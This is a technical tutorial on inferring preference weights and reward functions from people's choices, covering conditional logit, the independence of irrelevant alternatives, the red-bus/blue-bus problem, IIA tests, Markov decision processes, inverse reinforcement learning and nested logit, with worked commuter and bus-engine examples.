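# Inferring a reward function from people's sequential choices with nested logit and inverse reinforcement learning

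## The inference problem and its basic terms

Inferring a reward function from choices means working backwards from what a person did to numbers that describe what the person values. An analyst assumes that the person was trying, more or less successfully, to get good outcomes, and looks for the weights on time, money or effort that would explain the recorded decisions. Economists do this with discrete-choice models, which are statistical models of picking one option from a list. Computer scientists do it with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of methods for recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes some typical users: a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to quantify the risks and benefits behind physicians' treatment decisions, and an engineer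 with logs of expert drivers. The problem is "inverse" because the data in each case record situations and actions but not rewards.

### A year of one commuter's trips

A commuter's phone records every trip she makes to work for a year. On an ordinary morning, the highway takes 24 minutes, costs $3 in tolls and involves 4 turns. The back road takes 31 minutes, costs nothing and involves 11 turns, and she takes the highway. If she considered both routes and cared only about time, tolls and turns, then avoiding 7 minutes and 7 turns must be worth more than $3 to her. One day a crash stretches the highway trip to 33 minutes and she takes the back road, so avoiding 7 turns must be worth less to her than $3 plus 2 minutes. Each trip rules out some combinations of the weights she could place on time, tolls and turns, and because traffic varies, a year of trips rules out many of them.

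Minutes, dollars and turns are the *features* of a route, written x. The *preference weights*, written θ, say how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the route's *utility*, the number that ranks it against the alternatives. The part of utility that the analyst can see is the weighted sum

θ·x = θ_time × minutes + θ_cost × dollars + θ_turns × turns.

Utility is a constructed measure with no natural level or scale, as Train points out in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*. Adding 10 to the utility of both routes, or doubling both, doesn't change which one the commuter prefers. A single weight therefore means little by itself, but the ratio of two weights is meaningful. If θ_time is −0.1 per minute and θ_cost is −0.4 per dollar, she would pay 25 cents to save a minute, or $15 an hour, whatever the units of utility.

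The *choice set* is the list of options that the analyst assumes the commuter could have taken. Train requires the options to be mutually exclusive and the list to be complete and finite. If she sometimes drives to a station and boards a train, for example, "car" and "train" are no longer mutually exclusive, and the analyst has to list drive-and-ride as a separate option. The analyst has to assume the choice set because the phone records only the route she took, not the ones she considered. If she doesn't know the back road exists, her highway trips give no information about what $3 is worth to her, and the first inequality above is wrong.

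### Why the same person chooses differently on different days

Suppose traffic and tolls are the same each day, but she takes the highway on Monday and Tuesday and the back road on Wednesday. No fixed θ can make the highway strictly better on the first two days and the back road strictly better on the third.

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied real records of ten years of decisions by Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who had more than 20 years of experience in the job. In one group of 37 buses from 1975, all with the same model of engine, Zurcher replaced engines 33 times. The mileage at replacement ranged from 121,300 to 387,300, so he was responding to more than mileage.

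Train's account of this is that choices depend on some factors the researcher observes and some that the researcher doesn't. Given both, the choice is fully determined. The commuter knows that it is raining, that she slept badly and that she has a parcel to collect near the back road. The analyst knows none of this, so the analyst can only say how likely each choice is. A *random utility model* puts the idea into one line:

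U = θ·x + ε,

where ε stands for everything unseen and the analyst treats it as a random draw. The probability of the highway is then the probability of drawing values of ε that put the highway on top. The size of the random part is its scale, μ. With a large μ the unseen factors swamp minutes and dollars, and her choices look close to random. With a tiny μ she nearly always takes the route with the higher visible utility. To get actual numbers the analyst has to assume a distribution for ε, and the usual assumption gives the softmax formula, in which an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility.

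Computer scientists more often attribute the randomness to the behaviour itself, assuming that people make mistakes or randomize between options. Kang shows that the two accounts, in their standard forms, imply the same choice probabilities, so an analyst cannot determine which is true from any amount of trip data.

Probabilities also let us score candidate weights. The *likelihood* of θ is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to the recorded choices. Suppose one candidate θ gives the highway an 80 per cent chance on Monday and Tuesday, and the back road a 30 per cent chance on Wednesday, when slightly different traffic was expected. Its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.192. Another candidate gives 60, 60 and 50 per cent, for a likelihood of 0.18, so the first fits slightly better. A model without randomness would give the choices on Monday and Tuesday a probability of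 1 and the choice on Wednesday a probability of 0, so the likelihood would be 0. One such inconsistent choice in a year of records would rule out every θ. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this statistical degeneracy. It is why the inference needs a model of choice probabilities as well as a utility function. The estimated weights depend on both, so a wrong assumption about ε can distort θ even when the analyst has measured every minute and dollar correctly.

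### Choices that lead to further choices

A commuter makes a series of decisions, and the early ones affect which later ones she faces. The standard description of such a problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Each *state* s is a situation in which she might have to decide, described by her position on the road network, the time and the visible traffic. Her *actions*, a, are the moves available in that state, such as turning onto the bridge. The *transition probability* p(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, for instance that turning onto the bridge puts her in a queue. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how she got there.

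The *reward*, r(s, a), is the utility of one step, excluding its later consequences. For the commuter, r(s, a) = θ·x(s, a), where x now measures the minutes, dollars and turns of the next stretch of road. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. It hardly matters over a half-hour drive, but it matters a great deal for Zurcher, who pays about $8,000 to replace an engine this month so that he can avoid breakdowns in later years.

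A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state: at the river, say, the bridge 20 per cent of the time and the river road 80 per cent. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on,

V(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

and the *action value* is the reward of one action plus the discounted value of where it leads,

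Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over the possible next states s′.

The immediate reward r and the action value Q can rank the same two routes differently. The bridge takes 2 minutes to cross. After it the commuter has a 70 per cent chance of clear streets and 6 more minutes, and a 30 per cent chance of a queue and 20 more. The river road takes 5 minutes and then reliably 6 more. With a reward of −1 per minute and γ = 1, the bridge has an action value of −(2 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 20) = −12.2 and the river road has one of −11, so she takes the river road. An analyst who looked only at the next stretch would see her choose 5 minutes over 2, conclude that she prefers longer travel times, and give the weight on time the wrong sign.

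*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) is the closest real counterpart to this example. It uses GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering 12 weeks and over 100,000 miles. The MDP has more than 300,000 states, one per road segment, and 900,000 actions, the possible moves at intersections. It assumes that transitions are certain, so a left turn always puts the driver on the street to the left and traffic doesn't affect the dynamics. It also assumes that the weights are the same for every destination, which let Ziebart and colleagues pool thousands of trips with different endpoints into one estimate of θ. This second assumption may not hold for someone rushing to an airport.

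### Three aims, and the alternative of imitation

Analysts want these models for different purposes, and a model can do well at one and badly at another.

The least demanding purpose is to predict behaviour under familiar conditions. Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 7,403 held-out trips. Given the start and destination, its most likely route matched on average 79 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route from road speeds. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same group used learned route preferences to predict a driver's next turn and the destination of a half-finished trip. Prediction does not require the weights to have any meaning. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) remarked that researchers can use or misuse the logit model (the economists' version of softmax) without any reference to a theory of choice.

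Recovering what people value is harder, because the weights themselves are the result. Ziebart and colleagues converted their weights into seconds of driving, which shows how many extra seconds a driver would accept to avoid a given kind of turn. Each extra road segment, for example, counts as 1.4 seconds, in addition to the seconds assigned to the road's features. A city that wants to know whether a new toll leaves a commuter better or worse off needs numbers of this kind, which a forecast of her route doesn't provide.

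Another task is predicting behaviour after a change, which later sections call counterfactual prediction. A classic test was the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a rail network around San Francisco. Before it opened, the economist Daniel McFadden and his team surveyed travellers and forecast that it would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. McFadden writes in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using buses once BART was running. The first error raised the BART forecast and the second lowered it, so one accurate total is weak evidence that the weights behind it were right, even for a mode of transport that didn't exist when the team collected its data.

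An analyst who needs only the first kind of prediction can skip rewards and copy the policy, which computer scientists call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. For the commuter, the analyst records how often she turns each way in each state and predicts that she will keep doing the same. One advantage of this method is that the analyst doesn't have to assume she is pursuing anything. But if the city closes the bridge, the table of frequencies has no entry for her new situation. A reward function is better here in principle, because the analyst can delete the bridge from the MDP, keep θ, and recompute the best route. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, make the strong claim that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

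Economists make the same distinction between structural models, which estimate preferences, and reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour. Rawat and Rust accept that reduced-form models can predict the effect of a policy change when the past contains enough similar changes. They give Denmark as a case where this fails, because it has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its history hardly shows how people would buy cars under a low tax. They also acknowledge that a reward estimate that mixes up preferences with the environment in which people acted will give misleading predictions in a new environment, much as imitation does, and that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. The correct reward transfers to new environments, but knowing that one has it requires assumptions from outside the data.

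### Two lines of descent

The economic line of work began with theories of probabilistic choice developed by the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. McFadden turned these theories into models that could be fitted to survey data, and his working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* dates from November 1972. Planners at the time relied on gravity models, which predict traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them, by analogy with the attraction between two masses. Such models are of little use for studying the effects of rerouting a bus line. McFadden's team, whose motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel," modeled the choices of individual travelers instead.

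Early random utility models of travel treated choices one at a time. Rust put random utility inside a Markov decision process to model how Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. In the model, Zurcher weighs an expensive overhaul now against the risk of a breakdown later. Rust used the replacement records to estimate the costs that would explain these decisions, including the lost goodwill of stranded passengers, which he could not observe directly. In a footnote, Rust describes this as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, where one assumes the objective and derives the best replacement rule. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

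Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed recognisably the same problem in computer science, which was to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Assuming optimal behaviour caused trouble because real demonstrators are inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues replaced the perfect demonstrator with a probability distribution over whole routes, in which better routes are exponentially more likely. Their formula is very close to McFadden's, though they reached it from a different direction. The approach has since been applied at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

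An analyst can use the two fields' tools in a single order. The analyst first fits a model of single choices, because every later step reuses it, and then groups similar options, since two routes over the same bridge share the same unseen traffic. The next steps are to account for the future consequences of each action, compute θ from whole sequences, and account for the overlap between paths. The analyst must finish these steps before identifying what the data leave undetermined and choosing assumptions to settle it, examining what happens if people don't choose as the model assumes, and testing the inferred reward on behaviour not used to estimate it.

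## Estimating preference weights from single choices with conditional logit

Turning the random utility model, U = θ·x + ε, into choice probabilities requires a distribution for ε. McFadden's *conditional logit* assumes that each option's ε is drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. These assumptions produce the softmax formula and make the weights easy to estimate, but the independence assumption also causes the model's best-known failure.

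### From Gumbel draws to the softmax

A Gumbel draw with scale μ falls below t with probability

Pr(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t/μ)).

Its curve has a longer tail on the right than on the left, and its standard deviation is about 1.28μ. The visible utility of option i is V_i = θ·x_i. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire obtains the choice probabilities by reducing a choice among many options to a choice between option i and the best of the others.

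The best of the others has a utility below t only if all of them do. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

Pr(best of the others ≤ t) = Π exp(−e^(−(t − V_j)/μ)) = exp(−e^(−t/μ) Σ e^(V_j/μ)),

where the product and the sum run over every option j except i. The result is another Gumbel distribution with the same scale, shifted to

V* = μ ln Σ e^(V_j/μ).

So the best of the other options behaves like a single option with visible utility V*. V* is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or *log-sum*. It is also the expected utility of the best option in the group, up to a constant, and later models use it heavily.

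The difference between two independent Gumbel draws with the same scale follows the logistic distribution, so option i beats its strongest rival with probability

P_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_i − V*)/μ)) = e^(V_i/μ) / (e^(V_i/μ) + e^(V*/μ)).

By the definition of V*, the term e^(V*/μ) is just the sum of e^(V_j/μ) over the other options. Substituting it gives the softmax,

P_i = e^(V_i/μ) / Σ_j e^(V_j/μ), with the sum now running over the whole choice set.

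Analysts choose the Gumbel distribution mostly for practical reasons. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes the softmax as the "analytically convenient" case. Thurstone's older theory used normal draws, which give similar predictions except for very lopsided choices. But with several options, normal draws turn the choice probabilities into multiple integrals with no closed formula. McFadden also reports that if the draws are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution yields the softmax.

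### A choice between two trips

Set μ to 1 for now, and suppose a commuter in Britain has weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per pound. She can take a 30-minute trip for £2 or a 20-minute trip for £5. Their visible utilities are

slow trip: −0.1 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 = −4
fast trip: −0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = −4.5

and she takes the slow one with probability e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−4.5)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62 per cent.

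The ratio of the two weights, her *value of time*, is 20p a minute, or £12 an hour. The fast trip costs £3 more and saves ten minutes, which works out at £18 an hour, so she usually turns it down. If the fast trip's price fell to £4, she would choose each trip half the time.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) says this ratio can be interpreted as a value of time only with a correct choice set, a correct utility function, a normalised scale and a treatment of *endogeneity*, which is correlation between a feature and the unobserved part of utility. Suppose the £5 train also has better seats, but the analyst has no record of them. Travellers who pay for the seats will seem to mind the price less than they do. The estimated weight on cost will then be too close to zero, and the estimated value of time too high.

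### Fitting the weights

In practice the analyst sees the choices and has to find the weights. The usual method is to maximise the likelihood or, equivalently, its logarithm, which turns the product over choices into a sum. With μ = 1 and n numbering the recorded choices,

LL(θ) = Σ_n [ θ·x_n,chosen − ln Σ_j e^(θ·x_nj) ].

When utility is linear in θ, this function is concave, so it has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. The first term in the bracket is linear in θ. The second is the log of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which curves upwards, so subtracting it makes the whole function curve downwards. McFadden adds that the curvature at any given θ doesn't depend on which options people chose, a property that helped make efficient programs possible in the 1970s. If a neural network replaces θ·x, the function is no longer guaranteed to be concave.

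The slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

gradient = Σ_n [ x_n,chosen − Σ_j P_nj x_nj ].

For each choice, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the features of the chosen option minus the average features predicted by the model's current probabilities. If people take longer trips than the model predicts, the gradient for minutes is positive, and the weight on minutes, which is negative, should rise towards zero. At the maximum, the total of each feature over the chosen options equals the total the model predicts.

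Suppose the commuter faces the pair of trips above on 100 mornings and takes the slow one 62 times. The analyst starts from a bad guess of −0.3 per minute and −0.5 per pound, which values her time at £36 an hour. These weights give the slow trip a probability of 18 per cent. The predicted average trip therefore takes 21.8 minutes and costs £4.45, while her real average is 26.2 minutes and £3.14. The gradient per trip is the real average minus the predicted one, or +4.4 for minutes and −1.31 for pounds. The analyst adds 0.02 times the gradient to the weights, which moves them to about −0.21 and −0.53. The predicted share of slow trips rises from 18 to 37 per cent, and the implied value of time drops to £24 an hour.

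More steps of this kind bring the prediction to 62 per cent, but the weights stop at about −0.12 and −0.55 rather than −0.1 and −0.5. Starting from zero for both weights, the same procedure stops at +0.045 per minute and −0.013 per pound. These weights fit the 100 mornings exactly as well, but they would mean that she enjoys long journeys. Because every morning offers the same trade of ten minutes against £3, the choices fix only the combination 10θ_time − 3θ_cost, and all pairs of weights that give the same value for it fit equally well.

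Variation in prices solves this. Suppose that on another 100 mornings the fast trip costs £3, and she takes the slow one 38 times. These choices put 10θ_time − θ_cost at about −0.5, and the earlier ones put 10θ_time − 3θ_cost at about +0.5. The only weights that satisfy both equations are θ_time ≈ −0.1 and θ_cost ≈ −0.5.

If some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, no finite weights maximize the likelihood, because scaling up that set always raises it further. This happens most often in small samples, and software may report very large weights instead of an error.

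### Standard errors

How sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak shows how precisely the choices determine the weights. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, give the formula. Let x̄_n = Σ_j P_nj x_nj be the average features that the model expects in choice n. The curvature, with its sign reversed, is

I = Σ_n Σ_j P_nj (x_nj − x̄_n)(x_nj − x̄_n)ᵀ,

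a table with one row and one column per feature. The analyst inverts it, and the square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. A choice contributes a lot to I when the options differ widely in their features and the model finds the decision close. A choice that the model considers a foregone conclusion contributes almost nothing.

For the commuter's 200 mornings, the standard errors are about 0.033 for the weight on minutes and 0.15 for the weight on pounds, or around 30 per cent of each weight. The value of time, which is the ratio of the two weights, has a standard error of about £1.80 an hour, or 15 per cent. It is more precise than either weight because the errors in the two weights are strongly correlated. A sample that overstates her sensitivity to time tends to overstate her sensitivity to money too, and dividing one weight by the other cancels most of that error.

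These figures assume that the model is right and that the 200 choices are independent. A sore knee that lasts a month affects about twenty mornings, and the formula will then usually make the estimates look more precise than they are. When the data cover many travellers, analysts commonly guard against this by treating each person's choices as one cluster. They can also estimate the curvature from the products of the individual terms in the gradient. In a large sample, the two curvature estimates agree if the model is correct. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models*, by Amengual, Fiorentini and Sentana, derives a simple form of the test for a gap between them.

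The log-likelihood above assumes that the analyst selected people without regard to what they chose. A survey handed out on board a bus breaks that assumption. McFadden warns that maximising the ordinary formula on such data generally gives inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however large the sample grows. Charles Manski and Steven Lerman worked out how to correct for this by reweighting the observations.

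### What the weights don't reveal

Only differences in utility affect choice, so anything that is the same for all options, such as the commuter's income or the weather, drops out of the softmax unless the analyst lets it affect the options differently. Hausman and McFadden had to do this with household size in a model of whether American households owned a gas clothes dryer, an electric one or none. They gave household size one weight for electric dryers and another for having no dryer, and fixed its weight for gas dryers at zero. The estimated weight for having no dryer was −0.38 per person, which means that each extra person makes having no dryer less attractive compared with owning a gas one, though it doesn't show how much anybody likes gas dryers.

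The scale of the noise is also invisible. Utility enters the softmax only as θ·x/μ, so the choices determine θ/μ and can't separate the two. Analysts usually set μ to 1 and estimate the weights on that footing. (Many textbooks, and Bierlaire too, use μ for the inverse of the scale as defined here, so that a large μ means little noise.)

This matters most when comparing groups. Suppose commuters in Leeds and Bristol both have true weights of −0.1 on time and −0.5 on money, but unseen factors have twice the scale in Bristol. The analyst will estimate −0.1 and −0.5 for Leeds and −0.05 and −0.25 for Bristol. The Bristol estimates are smaller because choices there are noisier, perhaps only because the analyst has worse data on those trips, and not because people there care less about time and money. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the ratio of the weights, which is £12 an hour in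 both cities because μ cancels when one weight is divided by the other.

As Bierlaire points out, a scale that the data don't identify still exists, and it matters when someone applies the model in a new context. An analyst who applied the Leeds weights to Bristol would forecast that 62 per cent of people take the slow trip. The true figure would be 56 per cent, so the forecast would be wrong even though the weights give exactly the right value of time.

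### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide the softmax probability of option i by that of option k. Both have the same denominator, and it cancels:

P_i / P_k = e^(V_i/μ) / e^(V_k/μ) = e^((V_i − V_k)/μ).

The odds between two options don't depend on any third option, a property called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). The odds between the slow trip and the fast trip are 1.65 to 1, whether or not the commuter can also cycle, take a taxi or work from home.

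Suppose she buys a bicycle, and cycling takes 45 minutes and costs nothing, giving it a utility of −4.5. The slow trip's share falls from 62 to 45 per cent and the fast trip's from 38 to 27, so each loses the same fraction of its original share, about 27 per cent. Conditional logit always predicts that a new option will draw from the existing ones in proportion to their shares, however much it resembles one of them.

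When IIA holds, an analyst can estimate the weights from a subset of the options, which helps when a city has thousands of possible routes. The analyst can also forecast demand for a new service by adding one term to the denominator. In 1959, the psychologist Luce took a version of IIA as an axiom and derived the formula from it.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu objected a year later in a review of Luce's book. McFadden's 1974 paper on conditional logit restated the objection using a travel example, and transport researchers now illustrate it with coloured buses.

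Suppose half the commuters in a town drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then introduces a red bus with the same route, timetable and fare, and nobody cares about the colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But the three options have equal visible utilities, so conditional logit gives each of them a probability of one third. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to a bus when the red one is introduced.

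The error comes from multiplying the probabilities, which requires each option to have its own independent draw of ε. But a commuter who dislikes the blue bus for reasons the analyst can't see, such as a long walk to the stop, dislikes the red bus for the same reasons. The two buses share one draw, so adding the red bus gives the commuter no new chance of a high draw. Because the model treats the draws as independent, the log-sum formula raises the expected utility of going by bus by μ ln 2, or about 0.69μ, when the true gain is zero.

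McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles, and extends it to any model that computes choice probabilities only from a single average score for each option. Such a model can't account for similarity between options, so replacing the exponential with another increasing function doesn't help. The model has to let the unobserved utilities of similar options be correlated, as nested logit does.

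Real cases are less extreme. For example, two routes that cross the same bridge share the unseen traffic on the bridge but not the traffic after it. The proportional pattern is then only somewhat wrong, and the error is harder to notice.

### Testing for IIA

If IIA holds, deleting an option and everyone who chose it should leave the weights roughly where they were. Hausman and McFadden turned this idea into a test, which *Econometrica* published in 1984. The analyst estimates the weights on the full choice set C and again on a reduced set A, and computes

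T = (θ_A − θ_C)ᵀ [cov(θ_A) − cov(θ_C)]⁻¹ (θ_A − θ_C),

where cov stands for the estimated covariance matrix, the inverse of I above. T measures how far the weights have moved compared with how far chance alone would move them. Under IIA it follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, normally with as many degrees of freedom as there are weights to compare.

Hausman and McFadden's data on dryers show how much the estimated weights can depend on which options are in the model. Of 1,408 households, 961 had a dryer. With gas, electric and no dryer all in the model, the weights implied that a household would pay only 81 cents more for a dryer to save a dollar a year in running costs. If a dryer lasts eight years, that means discounting the future at about 120 per cent a year. Hausman and McFadden then dropped the households without a dryer and estimated the choice between gas and electric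 alone. The weight on purchase price stayed the same, but the weight on running costs nearly tripled and the implied discount rate fell to about 40 per cent, in line with other studies of appliances. The test statistic T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, which rejects the model at the 1 per cent level. When they dropped electric dryers instead, T was 94.1 and the weight on running costs had the wrong sign.

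The test nevertheless has a poor reputation. The matrix in the middle of the formula should be positive, because discarding data reduces precision, but its estimate sometimes isn't. This can make T negative, which is impossible for a chi-squared variable. Hausman and McFadden got negative values themselves. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes them to an improper variance matrix and warns that the same fault can make the test misleading even when T is positive.

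The analyst also has to choose which option to drop, and the number of possible tests grows with the choice set. In an artificial example with three options and 1,000 choices, Hausman and McFadden calculated the test's performance exactly. It falsely rejected IIA at almost exactly the intended rate of 5 per cent. But when the unseen utilities of two options had a correlation of about 0.1, the test rejected IIA only 8 or 10 per cent of the time, depending on the option dropped. At a correlation of 0.36, it rejected IIA 75 or 80 per cent of the time.

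Later simulations gave less favourable results. Fry and Harris (1996), in *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Property*, found that most tests that split up the choice set perform very badly in small samples. Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three most widely discussed tests. Nicholas (2006), a political scientist who summarised an earlier version of their work for users of the statistics program Stata, reported that the Hausman-McFadden test had the wrong rate of false rejections for some kinds of data, even with more than 1,000 observations.

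A rejection is also hard to interpret. Hausman and McFadden describe their test as a joint test of IIA and of the choice of features. Their data recorded which dryers people owned in 1975 but not when they bought them, so the running costs in the model may not be the ones buyers had in mind. Either this mismatch or correlation among the unobserved utilities could have moved the weights. Rouwendal, in a Tinbergen Institute discussion paper, argues that such tests can detect only mistakes in the observed part of utility and provide no information about IIA. He shows that if the model has a separate constant for every option, the data can't distinguish logit from a more general random utility model. Statistical Horizons, a company that runs statistics courses, takes a milder view. It says the result depends critically on how the analyst specifies the utilities, but that data can in principle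 refute a logit model even when everyone has the same choice set.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. The softmax can reproduce any pattern of choice probabilities if the utility of each option may depend on the features of all the others, so data can refute only the combination of the softmax with a restricted form of utility, such as θ·x. A rejection shows that this combination is wrong. It doesn't show that the commuters are irrational, since people with perfectly stable preferences would violate IIA in the case of the buses. Nor does it show that correlated draws are the cause, since tastes that differ from person to person can produce the same violation. A pass is also weak evidence, because the test often misses mild correlation.

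Data in which the choice set changes are more informative. Before the red bus is introduced, the even split between car and blue bus requires their utilities to be equal. If the split afterwards is a half, a quarter and a quarter, the car's utility must exceed the blue bus's by μ ln 2. No fixed utilities satisfy both conditions, however many constants the analyst adds. Without such a change, the decision whether to use the model rests largely on what the analyst knows about the options. Nicholas relays the advice in Long and Freese's statistics textbook to use the model only when the options are clearly distinct.

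## Grouping similar options with nested logit

Nested logit drops conditional logit's assumption that every option has its own independent draw of ε. The analyst sorts the options into groups, called *nests*. Draws within a nest can then be correlated, while draws in different nests stay independent. In the commuter's town, one nest holds the two buses and the other holds only the car.

Moshe Ben-Akiva introduced nested logit in his 1973 thesis on travel demand. Five years later, McFadden derived it from random utility in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. He was studying how people choose homes, and homes in the same community share attractions that the analyst doesn't observe.

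### From correlated draws to choice probabilities

Set μ to 1. McFadden's *generalized extreme value* distribution is a family of joint distributions for the draws of all the options at once. The member that produces nested logit is

Pr(ε₁ ≤ t₁, …, ε_J ≤ t_J) = exp(−Σ_m (Σ_{i in m} e^(−t_i/λ_m))^(λ_m)),

where the outer sum runs over the nests and the inner sum over the options in nest m. Each draw taken alone still has the ordinary Gumbel distribution. The *dissimilarity parameter*, λ_m, controls how closely the draws in nest m move together. At λ_m = 1 the expression splits into a product of separate Gumbel probabilities, so the draws are independent. As λ_m approaches 0, all the draws in the nest become the same draw.

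Putting t_i = t − V_i into the formula for the options of nest m gives the distribution of the best utility in the nest:

Pr(best in nest m ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t) (Σ_{i in m} e^(V_i/λ_m))^(λ_m)).

This is a Gumbel distribution again, shifted to

W_m = λ_m ln Σ_{i in m} e^(V_i/λ_m).

W_m is the log-sum of the nest, also known as its *inclusive value*. The nests are independent of one another, so each behaves like a single option with visible utility W_m, and the choice between them follows the softmax:

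P(nest m) = e^(W_m) / Σ_k e^(W_k).

Within a nest, part of what the analyst can't see is common to the options and cancels when the commuter compares them. The difference between two draws then follows a logistic distribution with scale λ_m instead of 1, which gives another softmax with less noise:

P(i | nest m) = e^(V_i/λ_m) / Σ_{j in m} e^(V_j/λ_m).

The probability of option i is P(nest m) × P(i | nest m). Multiplying is valid because, under this distribution, the utility of the best option in a nest is independent of which option it is.

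McFadden's result is more general. Any function G of the quantities y_i = e^(V_i) defines a valid random utility model, with choice probabilities P_i = y_i (∂G/∂y_i) / G, if G is non-negative, doubles when all its arguments double, grows without limit in each argument, and has mixed derivatives of alternating sign. The expected utility of the best option is then ln G, up to a constant. Setting G to the plain sum of the y_i gives conditional logit, and setting G = Σ_m (Σ_{i in m} y_i^(1/λ_m))^(λ_m) gives nested logit.

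The correlation between two draws in the same nest is 1 − λ². Each draw has variance π²/6, so the difference between two draws with correlation ρ has variance 2(1 − ρ)π²/6. That difference follows a logistic distribution with scale λ, which has variance 2λ²π²/6. Setting the two variances equal gives ρ = 1 − λ². *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models* (Heiss, 2002) uses the same relation. McFadden's 1978 paper gives the correlation for a pair of options as 1 − λ, which is a usable index of similarity because it also runs from 0 to 1, but it understates the correlation. At λ = 0.5, for example, it gives 0.5, while the correlation is 0.75.

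Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within a nest. For options i and k in nest m, P(nest m) cancels, so their odds are e^((V_i − V_k)/λ_m) regardless of the other options available. The odds between two options in different nests depend on everything in both nests, because adding an option to either one changes that nest's inclusive value, but they don't depend on what is in a third nest.

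### The bus problem solved

Give the car and both buses a visible utility of 0, and let λ = 0.5 for the bus nest. The inclusive value of the car is 0, since a nest with one option has no use for a λ. The inclusive value of the bus nest is 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, so

P(car) = 1 / (1 + e^0.35) = 1 / (1 + √2) = 0.414.

The buses share the remaining 0.586 equally, at 0.293 each. Other values of λ give other splits:

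| λ for the buses | Correlation of their draws | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.457 | 0.272 |
| close to 0 | close to 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The top row shows conditional logit, and the bottom row shows the intuitive split. At λ = 0.5, the car loses 17 per cent of its users when the red bus is added, and the blue bus loses 41 per cent. Under conditional logit, each would lose a third.

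The shares alone aren't enough to identify λ, because a conditional logit with a constant of 0.35 in favour of the car also gives 0.414, 0.293 and 0.293. The two models' predictions differ only when the options or their features change. If the company withdraws the red bus, conditional logit predicts that 59 per cent will drive, and nested logit predicts 50 per cent. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, therefore advise analysts to keep a pair of options fixed across several choice sets and vary the others. Changes in features can also help identify λ. If the blue bus becomes slower and most of the passengers it loses switch to the red bus, λ is low.

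### Fitting the model

The analyst can estimate θ and every λ together by maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices under the complete formula. Each choice contributes ln P(nest) + ln P(option | nest) to the log-likelihood. Unlike the log-likelihood of conditional logit, this function isn't guaranteed to be concave, so starting the search from several points is sensible.

An older method works nest by nest and needs only software for conditional logit. Suppose the commuter's true weight on time is −0.1 per minute and λ is 0.5 for the buses. The analyst first takes the mornings when she went by bus and fits the choice between red and blue. The weights that come out are θ/λ, so the weight on time is about −0.2. With these weights the analyst computes ln Σ e^(V_i/λ) for the bus nest on every morning, including those when she drove. A second conditional logit, between bus and car, uses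 this number as a feature. Its coefficient is the estimate of λ, about 0.5, and multiplying −0.2 by 0.5 recovers −0.1. (McFadden and Heiss give the name "inclusive value" to the logarithm before the multiplication by λ, which is why λ often appears in print as the coefficient of the inclusive value.)

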